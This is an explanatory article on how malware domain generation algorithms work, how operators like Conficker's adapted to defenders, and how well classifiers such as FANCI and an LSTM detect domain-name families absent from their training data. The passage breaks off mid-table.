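# What the failures of malware domain-name classifiers imply for detecting machine-generated text and code

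## Domain generation algorithms and the classifiers that detect them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is a routine in malware that computes many domain names. The operator registers a few of them so that infected machines can find the operator's server. Defenders train classifiers to recognise these names, and the classifiers usually score very well on algorithms represented in their training data. How well do they work on algorithms absent from that data, or on algorithms tuned to evade them? Does the answer also apply to detectors of AI-written text, machine-written code and malicious code?

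### From seed to connection

Computers on the internet reach each other through numerical IP addresses, while people and most programs use names such as example.org. To translate a name into an address, a machine queries a server in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the name does not exist, usually because nobody has registered it, the lookup fails and the server returns an error called NXDOMAIN.

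A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by one operator. The machines take their orders from a command server, so they need its address. If the malware's code contains one fixed address, an analyst can extract it and network administrators can block it, and the infected machines on those networks then lose contact with the server. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) avoids this by having the malware compute domain names instead of relying on a fixed address.

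The malware on an infected machine reads a seed, often the date, and runs a routine that turns it into a list of domain names. The list might begin with qetyxeg.com, puvywup.com and gahyfow.com, three names from the Simda malware family that appear in Plohmann (2015), *DGArchive*, a presentation on a large archive of generated domains. The machine looks up the names in order. The first two lookups fail, as do most of the others, but eventually one returns an address. The machine then connects, collects its instructions and perhaps uploads stolen data. The operator had already run the same routine with the same seed and registered that name, so the two sides didn't have to exchange a message to agree on it.

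Plohmann sorted 40 families by their seeds. In 22 of them, the list of domains changes with time, and anyone who has the algorithm and the seed can compute future lists. Another 16 ignore the date and always produce the same set. The last two, Torpig and Bedep, depend on information that nobody has in advance. Gen Digital's *When Malware Authors Study Algebra* (2026) explains that Bedep used the European Central Bank's published exchange rates, which made its future names much harder to predict.

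The arrangement favours the operator, who needs one working name while defenders have to block them all. Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues (2018) report in *FANCI* that an algorithm may generate from 1 to 10,000 names a day. Plohmann checked registration records for about 18.5 million generated domains and found that only 115,079 of them, or 0.62%, had ever been registered. Takedowns of three botnets accounted for 73% of those registrations, and another 9,646 names had belonged to someone before the malware appeared. That leaves about 22,000 names, roughly one in 840 of those generated, for all the operators together and for smaller interventions by defenders. *Dynamic Resolution* (2020), an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives cost as the reason defenders cannot realistically register every name first.

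An analyst who recovers both the algorithm and the seed can compute the list of generated domains and block them. Plohmann found that such lists almost never contain a legitimate site, except when the names are very short or made of dictionary words. But recovering the algorithm and seed is slow and cannot start without a sample of the malware. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, cite a survey in which public blocklists covered less than 1.2% of the generated domains it examined. Commercial lists covered between 0% and 99.5%, depending on the malware family.

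A classifier scores a new name by its resemblance to earlier examples, so it needs neither the algorithm nor the seed. Some detectors, called context-aware, also use failed lookups, registration records or other traffic from the same machine. Failed lookups are a clue because an infected machine produces so many of them, but healthy networks produce plenty too. Schüppen and colleagues recorded an average of 22.6 million a day at RWTH Aachen University in 2017. People mistype names (univresity.edu), devices look for servers that no longer exist, and Google's Chrome browser looks up random strings such as kaqoeizerbo to check whether anyone is tampering with its DNS replies.

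A name-only detector uses only the characters of a single domain name. This is harder than detection with additional data, and it is the task most like judging a text without knowing who wrote it.

### Four ways to build a name

*A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a taxonomy of DGAs that *A systematic literature review of adversarial domain generation and defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, 2026) still uses. The taxonomy has four generation schemes. The counts in the table come from Plohmann's 40 families of 2015.

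| Scheme | How it builds a name | Published example | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculates a sequence of numbers and converts each into a character | vlbqryjd.com (DirCrypt) | 34 |
| Hash | Applies a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of hexadecimal digits, and uses the string as the name | b83ed4877eec1997fcc39b7ae590007a.info (Bamital) | 2 |
| Word-list | Joins words from one or more lists | termacceptyear.com (Matsnu) | 3 |
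| Permutation | Rearranges the characters of a starting name | egtadobeflashplayer.net, from getadobeflashplayer.net (VolatileCedar) | 1 |

Arithmetic names tend to look like gibberish, but Simda's alternate consonants and vowels, so a person could almost pronounce them. Seven arithmetic families, including Cryptolocker and Ramnit, use only 25 of the 26 letters, and Plohmann was not sure whether this was deliberate or a mistake.

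Hash-based domain names stand out. Bamital's, for example, are always 32 characters long and use only 16 symbols. In one test, Schüppen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each malware family, and the Bamital classifier made no errors.

The word-list scheme is much harder to detect because its names consist of real words, so they have the letter statistics of real language. Its weakness is a limited vocabulary. The Pizd family, for example, joins two words from a list of 384, according to *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* (2019). That allows at most 384 × 384 = 147,456 names, and the same words recur across them.

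Permutation defeats a different kind of measurement, one that ignores letter order. The shuffled name has the same letters as the original, so its length and proportion of vowels are also the same.

### A random forest on hand-made features

The older way to build a name-only detector is to decide in advance which properties of a name might matter, calculate them, and give the resulting numbers to a general-purpose classifier. These properties are called features. Entropy is among the most common, and it measures how evenly a name spreads over its characters:

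H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the name's characters that are c, and the sum is over distinct characters. DirCrypt's vlbqryjd has eight letters, all different. Each has a share of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so each contributes 3/8 and the total is 3.00 bits. The ordinary name facebook also has eight letters, but o occurs twice. The six other letters contribute 3/8 each, or 2.25 together, and o contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.50, for a total of 2.75 bits.

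The entropy of DirCrypt's vlbqryjd is only a quarter of a bit higher than that of facebook. Short names limit what entropy can show, because a name of n characters cannot have an entropy above log₂ n bits. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Dynamic Resolution using Domain Generation Algorithms* (2025) gives 4.0 bits as an example of an alarm threshold, and no name of 16 characters or fewer can exceed it. Word-list names pass entropy checks even when they are long. Matsnu's termacceptyear, for example, has 14 letters but an entropy of only 2.90 bits, less than that of the eight-letter vlbqryjd. The proportion of vowels separates vlbqryjd from facebook far better, at zero for vlbqryjd and one half for facebook. Detectors therefore combine many features.

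FANCI, the system of Schüppen and colleagues, classifies domain names from failed lookups using 21 features, all calculated from the name alone. Twelve describe structure, such as length and the number of parts between dots. Seven are linguistic, such as the proportions of vowels and digits. The last two are entropy and the distribution of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. For runs of one, two and three characters, FANCI counts how often each run occurs and summarises the counts for each length in seven numbers, including the average and the maximum, so the 21 features become 41 numbers.

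Schüppen and colleagues work through the examples of a generated domain, dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net, and a harmless name from their university's network, bnxd.rwth-aachen.de. All the features below except length exclude dots and the public suffix (ddns.net or de).

| Feature | Generated name | Harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 | 19 |
| Distinct characters | 18 | 12 |
| Vowels as a share of letters | 0.30 | 0.21 |
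| Share of digits | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Share of characters in runs of consonants | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Entropy (bits) | 4.05 | 3.51 |

(The paper prints 3.64 for the harmless name's entropy, but its own formula gives 3.51.)

Two of these features would mislead a detector. The harmless name has fewer vowels and far longer runs of consonants because it contains abbreviations, so a detector that relied on pronounceability would flag the university's domain and miss the malware's.

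FANCI uses a random forest to combine the evidence. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the share of digits exceeds some value, and each path through the questions ends in a label, "benign" or "malicious". Training uses labelled examples to choose the questions and cut-off values. A random forest consists of many different trees and returns the label that most of them give. For the generated name above, trees that test digits or length could outvote trees that test vowels.

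### A network that reads characters in order

Two years before FANCI, Woodbridge and colleagues dropped hand-made features, arguing that they take a long time to devise and that malware authors can easily design around them. Their classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information from earlier elements.

Before the same generated name reaches the LSTM network, a preprocessing step removes the top-level domain (.net), converts the rest to lower case, replaces each character with an integer and pads the sequence to 75 positions. An embedding layer turns each integer into a list of 128 numbers, which the network adjusts during training. The LSTM layer receives these lists in order, starting with those for d, e, k, h and 1.

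Each of this layer's 128 units has an internal state and three gates that control it. A gate is a multiplier, typically between 0 and 1. The input gate sets how much of the new character enters the state, the forget gate sets how much of the old state remains, and the output gate sets how much the unit passes on. When the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 1, the state doesn't change, and when those values are reversed, the new character overwrites it. The network can therefore register that one character followed another, even with several others between them.

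After the last position, a final layer combines the 128 outputs into one score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (generated). At each training step, dropout randomly disables half of the connections into this layer, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Those data comprised the million most popular websites on the Alexa ranking and about 750,000 generated domains from 30 families. The LSTM therefore learned to distinguish generated names from those of popular sites, rather than from names produced by typing errors and misconfigured printers, as FANCI did.

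Woodbridge and colleagues compared an LSTM, which reads a name's characters in order, with a random forest trained on hand-made features. The training data included names from every family. On VolatileCedar, whose names are permutations, the LSTM caught 99% and the forest 46%. On Simda, whose names alternate consonants and vowels, the LSTM caught 92% and the forest 8%. The forest did better on a few small families, such as Symmi.

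Both classifiers still did poorly on names built from word lists. The LSTM caught 32% of the names from the Suppobox family and the forest caught none. Neither caught any from Matsnu. Woodbridge and colleagues attribute the LSTM's better result on Suppobox to the training data, which held about twenty times as many Suppobox names as Matsnu names, so Suppobox's words recurred often enough for the network to learn them. If they are right, the LSTM learned particular words rather than the general pattern of word-list names, and that would be of little help against a new list.

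### Measures of success

Both classifiers can produce a score, and a name counts as generated if its score is above a chosen threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of generated names that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate names that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms on a real network. In a test with all families in the training data, FANCI had a recall of 99.76% and a false-positive rate of 0.247%. The university's failed lookups contained 35.8 million different names in a month, so that rate implies about 88,000 false alarms. Lists of popular and local domains removed up to 90% of false alarms in one test on the same network. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez hold that practical use requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a condition that most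 of the defences in their review do not address.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen generated name above a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so detectors that perform very differently in practice can have similar AUROCs. The LSTM reached 0.9993, and a simpler model that counts pairs of adjacent characters reached 0.9939. But when Woodbridge and colleagues set both to catch 90% of generated names, the LSTM flagged 1 legitimate name in 10,000 and the simpler model flagged 1 in 550, about eighteen times as many.

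Papers also report precision, the share of flagged names that are generated, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all names that the detector labels correctly. Precision and accuracy depend on the proportion of generated names in the test. FANCI's tests used equal numbers of generated and legitimate names, a very different mix from normal network traffic.

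The way results are averaged across families can change how well a classifier appears to perform. A micro average counts every name equally, so large families dominate. A macro average calculates a result for each family, then counts every family equally. The LSTM's recall was 0.9937 by the micro average and 0.8571 by the macro average. Woodbridge and colleagues included legitimate names as a class of their own, which made up 58% of the test, and a single family, Banjori, made up another 23%. The LSTM got practically all of both right, so these two classes largely determined the micro average. In the macro average, Matsnu's 14 names, all missed, count as much as Banjori's 121,678. Woodbridge and colleagues considered the macro average the better guide because nobody knows how common each family is in real traffic.

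### Three kinds of test

A score also depends on how the researchers separated training data from test data. The usual method is a random split, which shuffles all the names and sets some aside for testing. Woodbridge and colleagues used cross-validation, dividing their data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. FANCI's main tests used five parts. A random split puts names from every large family in both the training and test data, so the test measures how well a detector recognises more names from generators it was trained on.

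A held-out test by family imitates the arrival of new malware by removing every name from certain families before training and then testing on those families. Woodbridge and colleagues held out their ten smallest families together, and the LSTM caught 99% of the names from one and none from another. Schüppen and colleagues left out one family at a time. They also ran a milder version that keeps the algorithm in the training data but withholds one of its seeds, as when an operator starts a new campaign with old software.

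The third kind of test splits the names by date. The detector trains on names collected up to a certain day and is tested on names from later years. In that time new families appear, old ones change or die out, and legitimate names drift as companies and naming fashions change. A test split only by family misses the drift in legitimate names, because its legitimate names usually come from the same period, and often the same network, as those in the training data. Schüppen and colleagues varied the network, but not the period, by training FANCI at the university and testing it on failed lookups from the industrial company Siemens. The false-positive rate was 0.87%, compared with 0.42% for a version trained at Siemens.

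## How botnet operators and defenders responded to each other

### Fixed addresses and the first generated names

Botnet malware used to carry a fixed list of domains, typically a few dozen, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. As defenders got better at blocking those domains, malware authors switched to generated ones.

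Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, made the technique famous, but earlier malware had already used it. In Plohmann's chronology, the Sality malware was generating part of its domain names in February 2006, and analysts publicly described the DGA of the Kraken botnet in April 2008. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez are therefore mistaken in crediting Conficker with the first operational use of a DGA.

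Defenders could also exploit generated domains. Anyone who works out the algorithm can register upcoming domains before the operator does and point them at their own server, called a sinkhole. The security company FireEye tried this against the Srizbi botnet in November 2008. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, a chronology from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, credits FireEye with some success. Plohmann judges the attempt less favorably because Srizbi's operator used the DGA to regain control after a takedown. In the same few months, researchers took over another botnet, Torpig, through its DGA.

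### Conficker and the registries

Conficker had infected millions of computers within a few months. Its early variants generated 250 names a day.

| Variant | Appeared | Names per day | Top-level domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C (Microsoft's D) | Early 2009 | 50,000 | 110 |

The security firm Support Intelligence responded first, copying FireEye's approach. It registered 500 names a day, enough to cover both variants A and B, and sent the infected machines to sinkholes. It paid the fees itself. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) estimates that 500 registrations cost thousands of dollars a day. In late January 2009, the firm asked ICANN for financial help.

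A meeting in Atlanta on 3 February led to a cheaper method, which was to block the names instead of buying them. Each top-level domain has a registry that decides which names can exist under it. The registries for .biz, .com, .info, .net and .org agreed that researchers would compute each day's list and the registries would stop the operator from registering any name on it. Microsoft announced the coalition, which became the Conficker Working Group, on 12 February.

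Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of a much more ambitious variant to 4 March. It generated 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains, most of them country domains. Piscitello quotes three analysts who called the new version "a direct retort" to the blocking. Microsoft had announced the coalition 20 days earlier, but Support Intelligence had been registering names since at least January, so Conficker's author may well have noticed the blocking before the announcement. The Rendon Group also concluded that the author was adapting to the defenders' methods.

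Registering 50,000 names a day at the old price would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars daily, so defenders could only block them, which now required help from more than 100 countries. ICANN staff began contacting each registry while analysts were still studying the variant, according to Microsoft. The variant would start using its new names on 1 April, four weeks after its discovery. Some country registries refused to block anything without a court order. The registries also had no mechanism for blocking names and no spare staff or money, and some of the names already had owners, according to notes from a registry panel published by ICANN.

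Registries' responses to Conficker were uneven. The registry operator Afilias said it had blocked over 300,000 names before 1 April, according to *Conficker*, an article on InternetNews.com. But *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) found that only 32% of the country registries surveyed had blocked the names or registered them for researchers, and 46% had set up monitoring.

The larger pool also made it harder for the operator to reach infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, according to *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* by Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues. If the operator registered one name, a given machine had a 1% chance of trying it that day. With k registered names, the chance of it trying at least one was about 1 − 0.99^k, so the operator needed about 69 registrations for a 50% chance of reaching a particular machine. Variant C reduced this problem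 by also letting infected machines exchange files directly in a peer-to-peer network, so an update that reached a few of them could spread to others without further use of DNS.

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the coalition had kept the author from gaining control of the botnet, and Piscitello saw little sign that the author routinely used the generated names. But nearly a million machines moved from the earlier variants to variant C despite the blocking, and millions stayed infected. Piscitello concluded that blocking registrations does not scale, because each increase in names and registries makes an oversight more likely.

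### Finding infected machines by their failed lookups

The defence against Conficker depended on analysts who had reverse-engineered the worm. Antonakakis and colleagues doubted that this would always be possible, since operators can update malware every hour and encrypt its important parts. Their system, Pleiades (2012), needs no malware sample. It uses the many failed domain lookups that a conventional DGA can hardly avoid causing.

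Each day, Pleiades collects the failed lookups on a network. It groups the names by similarity in length, letter frequencies and apparent randomness, and separately by which machines looked them up. Names that end up together in both groupings probably come from one algorithm running on several machines. Typing errors by different people may look alike, but they rarely come from the same set of machines. Pleiades then discards any group that matches a DGA it already has a model for, and builds a new model from each remaining group.

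In 15 months at a large North American internet provider, the system found twelve DGAs that it had no model for. Antonakakis and colleagues linked six of them to known malware, including Bamital and a new version of the banking malware Zeus. The other six matched no previously reported malware. On the day they were discovered, the DGAs were running on an average of 32 machines each in the provider's network, and one was running on only five.

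This is good evidence that defenders can detect a generator they have never seen. But Pleiades also misclassified five kinds of harmless names as new DGAs, including the random strings that Chrome looks up when it starts.

Pleiades was also far less consistent when it classified one name at a time. To find the operator's active server among the lookups that succeeded, it scored each name with a model of the DGA. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 100% for Bamital, 78% for Expiro and 16% for Boonana, even though each model was trained on 1,000 failed names from the same DGA. Much of the system's effectiveness therefore came from analyzing many failed names, from several machines, together.

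Antonakakis and colleagues expected some operators to try to mislead Pleiades once its design was public, but they reported no case of this.

### Computing every name in advance

Plohmann built DGArchive by reverse engineering malware one family at a time, which is the work Pleiades was meant to avoid. In late 2014, DGArchive covered 8 families and about 4 million domains. A year later, it covered 43 families and variants, about 280 seeds and more than 20 million domains.

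The method gives exact answers because the algorithm must always produce the same list from the same seed and date. Otherwise, the malware might not look up the domains its operator had registered. A defender who has reimplemented the algorithm and knows the seed can generate the same list and check whether a name is on it. This requires no threshold, and it works whether the names look like gibberish or English.

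A false alarm can occur only if someone else happens to use a name on the list, which is extremely unlikely for long random names. Plohmann's simplest example, a variant of the Pushdo malware, picks ten letters and one of five top-level domains, which allows 26¹⁰ × 5, or about 700 trillion, names. Another random name of the same form would have about one chance in 700 million of being on a blocklist of a million such names. A match is more likely for five-letter names, because there are only 26⁵, or about 12 million, under each top-level domain, and people like short names.

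The archive bears this out. Conficker's 125 million names included just 15 that another family also generated. With Conficker left out, Plohmann found a single name common to two families, wttttf.net. A match therefore identifies the malware family, and usually the seed and the campaign as well. Of the 9,646 names that already had owners before the malware appeared, 8,726 came from word-list families, and 856 of the others had only five or six characters. (One of the few remaining accidents was veterans.kz.)

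Police have used enumeration on a large scale. In *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues study the aftermath of a 2016 operation against Avalanche, a hosting service for several malware families. The 2017 and 2018 rounds alone covered about 1.7 million generated domains. The authorities could simply block the unregistered domains, but they had to decide whether to seize each registered one, because seizing a legitimate site interrupts somebody's business and leaving a malicious one alone may let the botnet recover.

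Defenders can predict a DGA's domains exactly only while their information is complete. If the operator changes the seed, the algorithm stays the same but the old list no longer contains the right names. cyber.wtf's *DGA classification and detection for automated malware analysis* (2017) illustrates this with two malware samples that share a DGA but use different seeds, and proposes describing each DGA in a way that doesn't depend on the seed. Srizbi's operator had done something similar years earlier. Different copies of the malware combined the date with different fixed numbers, so they produced different lists.

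Plohmann responded to new seeds by automating the search for them. For some families, a program ran fresh samples and extracted the seed from the computer's memory. Another program searched the DNS lookups from 1.2 million test runs of suspicious software. If a batch of names matched the length, alphabet and top-level domains of a known DGA but wasn't in the archive, it probably came from a new seed. A batch that matched no known DGA might have come from a new one.

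Unpredictable seeds prevent defenders from registering or blocking domain names far in advance. Antonakakis and colleagues recount that Torpig at one point used a character from the most popular search on Twitter as part of its seed, and later switched to the fifth most popular. Nobody could work out these names months ahead, but once Twitter had published the searches, defenders could compute the current list just as the infected machines did.

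New code is worse for defenders because analysts have to start over, and enumeration catches none of its domains until they have found and understood a sample. New code appeared often, with 25 of the 40 families in Plohmann's comparison surfacing in 2013 or later.

Enumeration mattered more as malware came to depend on DGAs. Plohmann and colleagues note that early malware used them mainly as a backup, while several newer botnets used them as the primary channel. Of the 40 families they compared, 28 had no other working way to find their server. A complete blocklist for one of those families could cut off every machine it had infected. Defenders still had to get the dates right. Plohmann and colleagues found 32 domains that someone, apparently a defender, had registered exactly one month after they stopped being useful.

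### Word lists and classifiers

Botnets were already generating domain names from dictionary words by 2013. Plohmann's 2015 comparison included two malware families that did this, Matsnu and Suppobox, and the reference given for Suppobox is an analysis from a 2013 security conference. Abbink and Doerr (2017), in *Popularity-Based Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, nevertheless described a switch from random letters to dictionary words as the "next obvious evolutionary step" for botnets. Their experiment was still useful because it showed that detectors relying on linguistic features would become significantly worse after such a switch.

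It's reasonable to guess that operators adopted word lists to get past detectors, since by 2012 several research groups were looking for random-seeming names, and a name made of words doesn't look random. But there is no evidence for this comparable to the evidence from Conficker, where a change followed a particular defensive measure and was aimed directly at it. Word lists also have a drawback for the operator. In one of Plohmann's word-list families, 8,434 of the 11,338 registered names had belonged to someone before the malware existed, so an infected machine that tries one of those may well reach a stranger's website.

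Suppobox cannot have been a reaction to neural-network classifiers, because when Woodbridge and colleagues published their LSTM in 2016, its training data already included Suppobox names.

Unlike earlier defences, the LSTM and later name-only detectors need neither a malware sample nor a day of failed lookups, so they can score a name the first time anyone looks it up. But scoring a name is less certain than checking it against a list, and it doesn't use evidence from the surrounding traffic.

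### Registering the whole list

Defenders can study a conventional DGA's algorithm inside the malware and look for its failed lookups on the network. Some operators now prevent both by running the algorithm privately, registering every name it generates, and putting a few of those names into each copy of the malware. Barnett, in *RDGAs*, an article for the DNS security company Infoblox, calls such a system a registered domain generation algorithm.

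Infoblox's *Registered DGAs* (2024) explains why that can still make sense, even though it resembles the fixed addresses DGAs were supposed to replace. Operators who spread malware by spam can send out new copies with new domains every day, or even every hour, and each wave infects some victims before anyone extracts the domains from a sample. A loader, which only installs other malware, may have finished by the time defenders block its server. And since all the domains exist, looking them up doesn't produce a burst of failed lookups.

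The loader Hancitor worked this way for years. One sample contained chopprousite.ru, patiennerrhe.com and thougolograrly.ru, which have no obvious pattern. But Infoblox noticed that the names across many samples reused certain fragments. In 2018 it built a statistical model of them and combined it with information about how the operator registered domains. Barnett writes that this let the company block Hancitor's domains before the campaigns that used them began. So a classifier can detect new names from a private algorithm, at least when it has earlier examples and registration data.

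The practice has become very common. Infoblox detected more than 2 million such domains in the six months to April 2024, about 11,000 a day, and sorted them into roughly 52,000 groups. It doesn't know what most of the groups are for. Spammers, phishing gangs and gambling sites all register names this way, and so do legitimate businesses. One owner, which Infoblox named Revolver Rabbit, had more than 500,000 domains. It looked criminal because over forty samples of the XLoader malware contained some of them, but Infoblox later established that it was an advertising network. Neither Infoblox nor the network can say whether criminals picked up some of the names after the network had dropped them. Infoblox was right that an algorithm had made the names, but it couldn't tell from that whether they were malicious.

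*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers about 1.52 million malicious domains first seen between January and May of that year. Among the domains that attackers had created themselves and that had registration records, over 77% were registered in bulk. The largest batch had 2,168 names, all registered in one day. Bulk registration doesn't prove that an algorithm chose the names, so the share of generated domains may be lower.

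*Gravity Falls* (2026) tracks how the domains used in text-message phishing changed from year to year. By early 2025, they combined a theme, such as road tolls or the state police, with a random ending. These names have to fool a person reading a message, and no infected machine computes them. Detecting them is therefore a different problem from the one botnet DGA detectors were built for, though both go by the same name.

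How much malware still uses a conventional DGA is less certain. In 2024 Infoblox said conventional DGAs were more popular with malware authors than registered names, and Barnett's examples include domains from an affiliate of the SocGholish malware operation. Infoblox's statement is one vendor's judgement, now two years old, and is weaker evidence than a count of active families like Plohmann's.

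Some malware does not depend on generated names. Peer-to-peer botnets such as Storm and Nugache operated without them before Conficker appeared. The version of Zeus that Pleiades found in 2011 tried a peer-to-peer network first and used its DGA only if that failed. Attackers can also take over legitimate websites. In the 2026 data, 10.7% of the malicious domains were classed as compromised, mainly because they were long established. A name-only detector cannot identify these domains, because their legitimate owners chose the names.

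### How far this was an arms race

Conficker is a good example of an arms race, in which each side responds to what the other has just done. Defenders blocked a few hundred domain names through a few registries, and a new variant used many more names across many more registries. The registries then coordinated on a scale nobody had attempted before.

The general move to DGAs also fits this pattern, though the evidence is less direct. Ollmann, writing for the security company Damballa, says that criminals adopted DGAs to evade blocklists and make it impractical for police to seize domains. Plohmann also lists the low price of domains and the usefulness of having a backup as motives. These are plausible inferences that defenders drew from how the malware works. But Ollmann also describes DGAs becoming a standard part of the kits criminals use to assemble malware, so someone who buys a kit gets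 a DGA even if defenders have never caused them trouble.

The case that bulk registration was a response to defenders is even weaker. Bulk registration does defeat systems that look for failed lookups, which Infoblox gives as an advantage. But spammers and advertisers also register names in bulk, and they never had failed lookups to hide. They need many domains, and an algorithm is a convenient way to get them.

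After 2016, "arms race" often refers to research in which the same field builds both the attacks and the defences. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez describe an arms race between generation and detection and write that attackers have begun to tune their generators against classifiers, but the 32 studies they review are academic papers. In one of the earliest cases, Anderson and Woodbridge, who helped create the LSTM classifier, also published DeepDGA, a generator tuned to evade detection, in 2016.

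The Conficker reports, the studies by Antonakakis and Plohmann, Infoblox's work on registered names and the 2026 review describe no case of a botnet operator deploying a generator tuned against a machine-learning classifier. The review cannot settle whether this has happened, because Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez excluded industry reports, where a case would probably appear first. They acknowledge that academic work may lag behind what attackers do. A tuned generator that worked well might also go unnoticed for a long time.

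Operators may have had little need for a generator designed to evade classifiers. Changing the seed defeats a blocklist, and registering every generated name eliminates failed lookups. Neither requires any knowledge of the defender's classifier. Most of the changes operators are known to have made produce names from a source the classifier hasn't seen, so its performance on unseen generators is a more pressing practical question than its resistance to deliberate evasion.

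## Detection of families absent from the training data

### Ten withheld families

When Woodbridge and colleagues withheld the ten smallest of their 30 families from training, the results varied greatly between families. The ten families had 2,419 names in total, about 0.3% of all the generated names. Removing them barely shrank the training set, so any large fall in recall must come from the classifier not having seen the family.

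The table compares this test with the ordinary test, in which the training data included every family. "Forest" refers to the random forest with hand-made features.

| Family | LSTM, family in training | LSTM, family withheld | Forest, family in training | Forest, family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedep | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fobber | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Dircrypt | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
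| Hesperbot | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Tempedreve | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Corebot | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cryptowall | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Symmi | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Beebone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matsnu | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average of the ten | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

(The paper prints 0.642 for the LSTM's average on withheld families, but its own figures average 0.574.)

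Beebone and Symmi account for nearly all of the LSTM's decline. The LSTM detected every Beebone name when it had trained on the family and none when it hadn't. It did about as well on five other families without training on them as with it. The small gains are probably due to chance, since the ordinary test had only 74 names from Tempedreve and 181 from Fobber.

The LSTM did poorly on Matsnu and Cryptowall when they were held out of training, but not because they were new to it. It missed all of Matsnu and 88% of Cryptowall even after training on them. Without the results from the ordinary test for comparison, the held-out results would have looked like failures to generalise.

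The test on withheld families contained no legitimate names, so it could not measure false positives. A classifier that flagged names as malicious more readily would have scored better on it.

### Why some new families are easy to catch

Woodbridge and colleagues also compared the families' letter frequencies, and the comparison explains most of the table. They described each family by the share p(c) of its characters that are a, b, c and so on, and measured how far apart two families are by the cosine distance:

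d(p, q) = 1 − Σ p(c)·q(c) / (√Σ p(c)² · √Σ q(c)²)

The distance between two families is 0 if they use every character in the same proportions and 1 if they have no characters in common. Woodbridge and colleagues then merged families that were close together, using a cut-off of 0.2.

Bedep, Dircrypt, Fobber, Hesperbot and Tempedreve all fell into one large group of families that pick letters more or less at random. Eleven other members of that group, including Ramnit and Cryptolocker, were in the training data. The LSTM caught between 84% and 99% of the names from the five withheld members.

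Some families absent from the training data closely resemble families in it. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, 2020) describes Dircrypt's names as 8 to 20 letters followed by .com. Ramnit's names are 8 to 19 letters, never including z, followed by .com or one of three other endings. A classifier that has learned to recognise Ramnit can therefore recognise Dircrypt too, although the two algorithms come from different malware.

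Beebone, Symmi and Corebot each formed a group of their own. Beebone's names have a rigid structure, as in ns1.backdates13.biz and ns1.backdates0.biz, and the LSTM could not learn that "backdates" was suspicious without examples. Symmi's names alternate vowels and consonants, as in hakueshoubar.ddns.net. The training data still included Simda, whose names do much the same, but this didn't help the LSTM detect Symmi. Evidently, a classifier trained on one family may not detect another, even when a person would recognise that both follow the same principle.

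Corebot is a partial exception, with a recall of 0.77 despite its unusual letter frequencies. Woodbridge and colleagues found an LSTM unit whose state grew during long random runs of letters and digits, and it responded to names from Ramnit, Cryptolocker and Corebot. So names from different families can resemble each other in ways that letter frequencies don't measure.

The training data included Banjori and Suppobox, which have letter frequencies similar to those of Matsnu and Cryptowall, but the LSTM still missed nearly all Matsnu and Cryptowall domains. Names built from word lists resemble each other, but they also resemble the names of popular websites. A new family is easy to detect if its names are closer to known generated names than to legitimate ones.

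The forest's success with Beebone and Symmi suggests that general measurements, such as length and the proportion of vowels, can help detect new families when learned character patterns do not. Woodbridge and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. Researchers had designed the features with known malware in mind, and all ten withheld families were known malware, so the choice of features may reflect those families even though their names were removed from the training data. The LSTM had no such advantage, but it still matched or beat the other classifiers on more of the ten families than the forest did.

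### Word lists and registration records

Curtin, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting DGA domains with recurrent neural networks and side information*, focused on word-list families. Their dataset contained about 1.28 million generated names from 41 families and 1.01 million legitimate names. They trained the detector on all but one family, then tested it on the omitted family mixed with legitimate names it had not seen.

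The researchers measured how closely a family's domain names resemble English by comparing runs of three to five characters in the names with those in a dictionary. They calculated the AUROC only for false-positive rates up to 1%. The scores appear to use the usual scale, so a score just below 0.5 means that the detector caught almost nothing in that range.

| Withheld family | Resemblance to English | LSTM, name only | Combined model with registration data |
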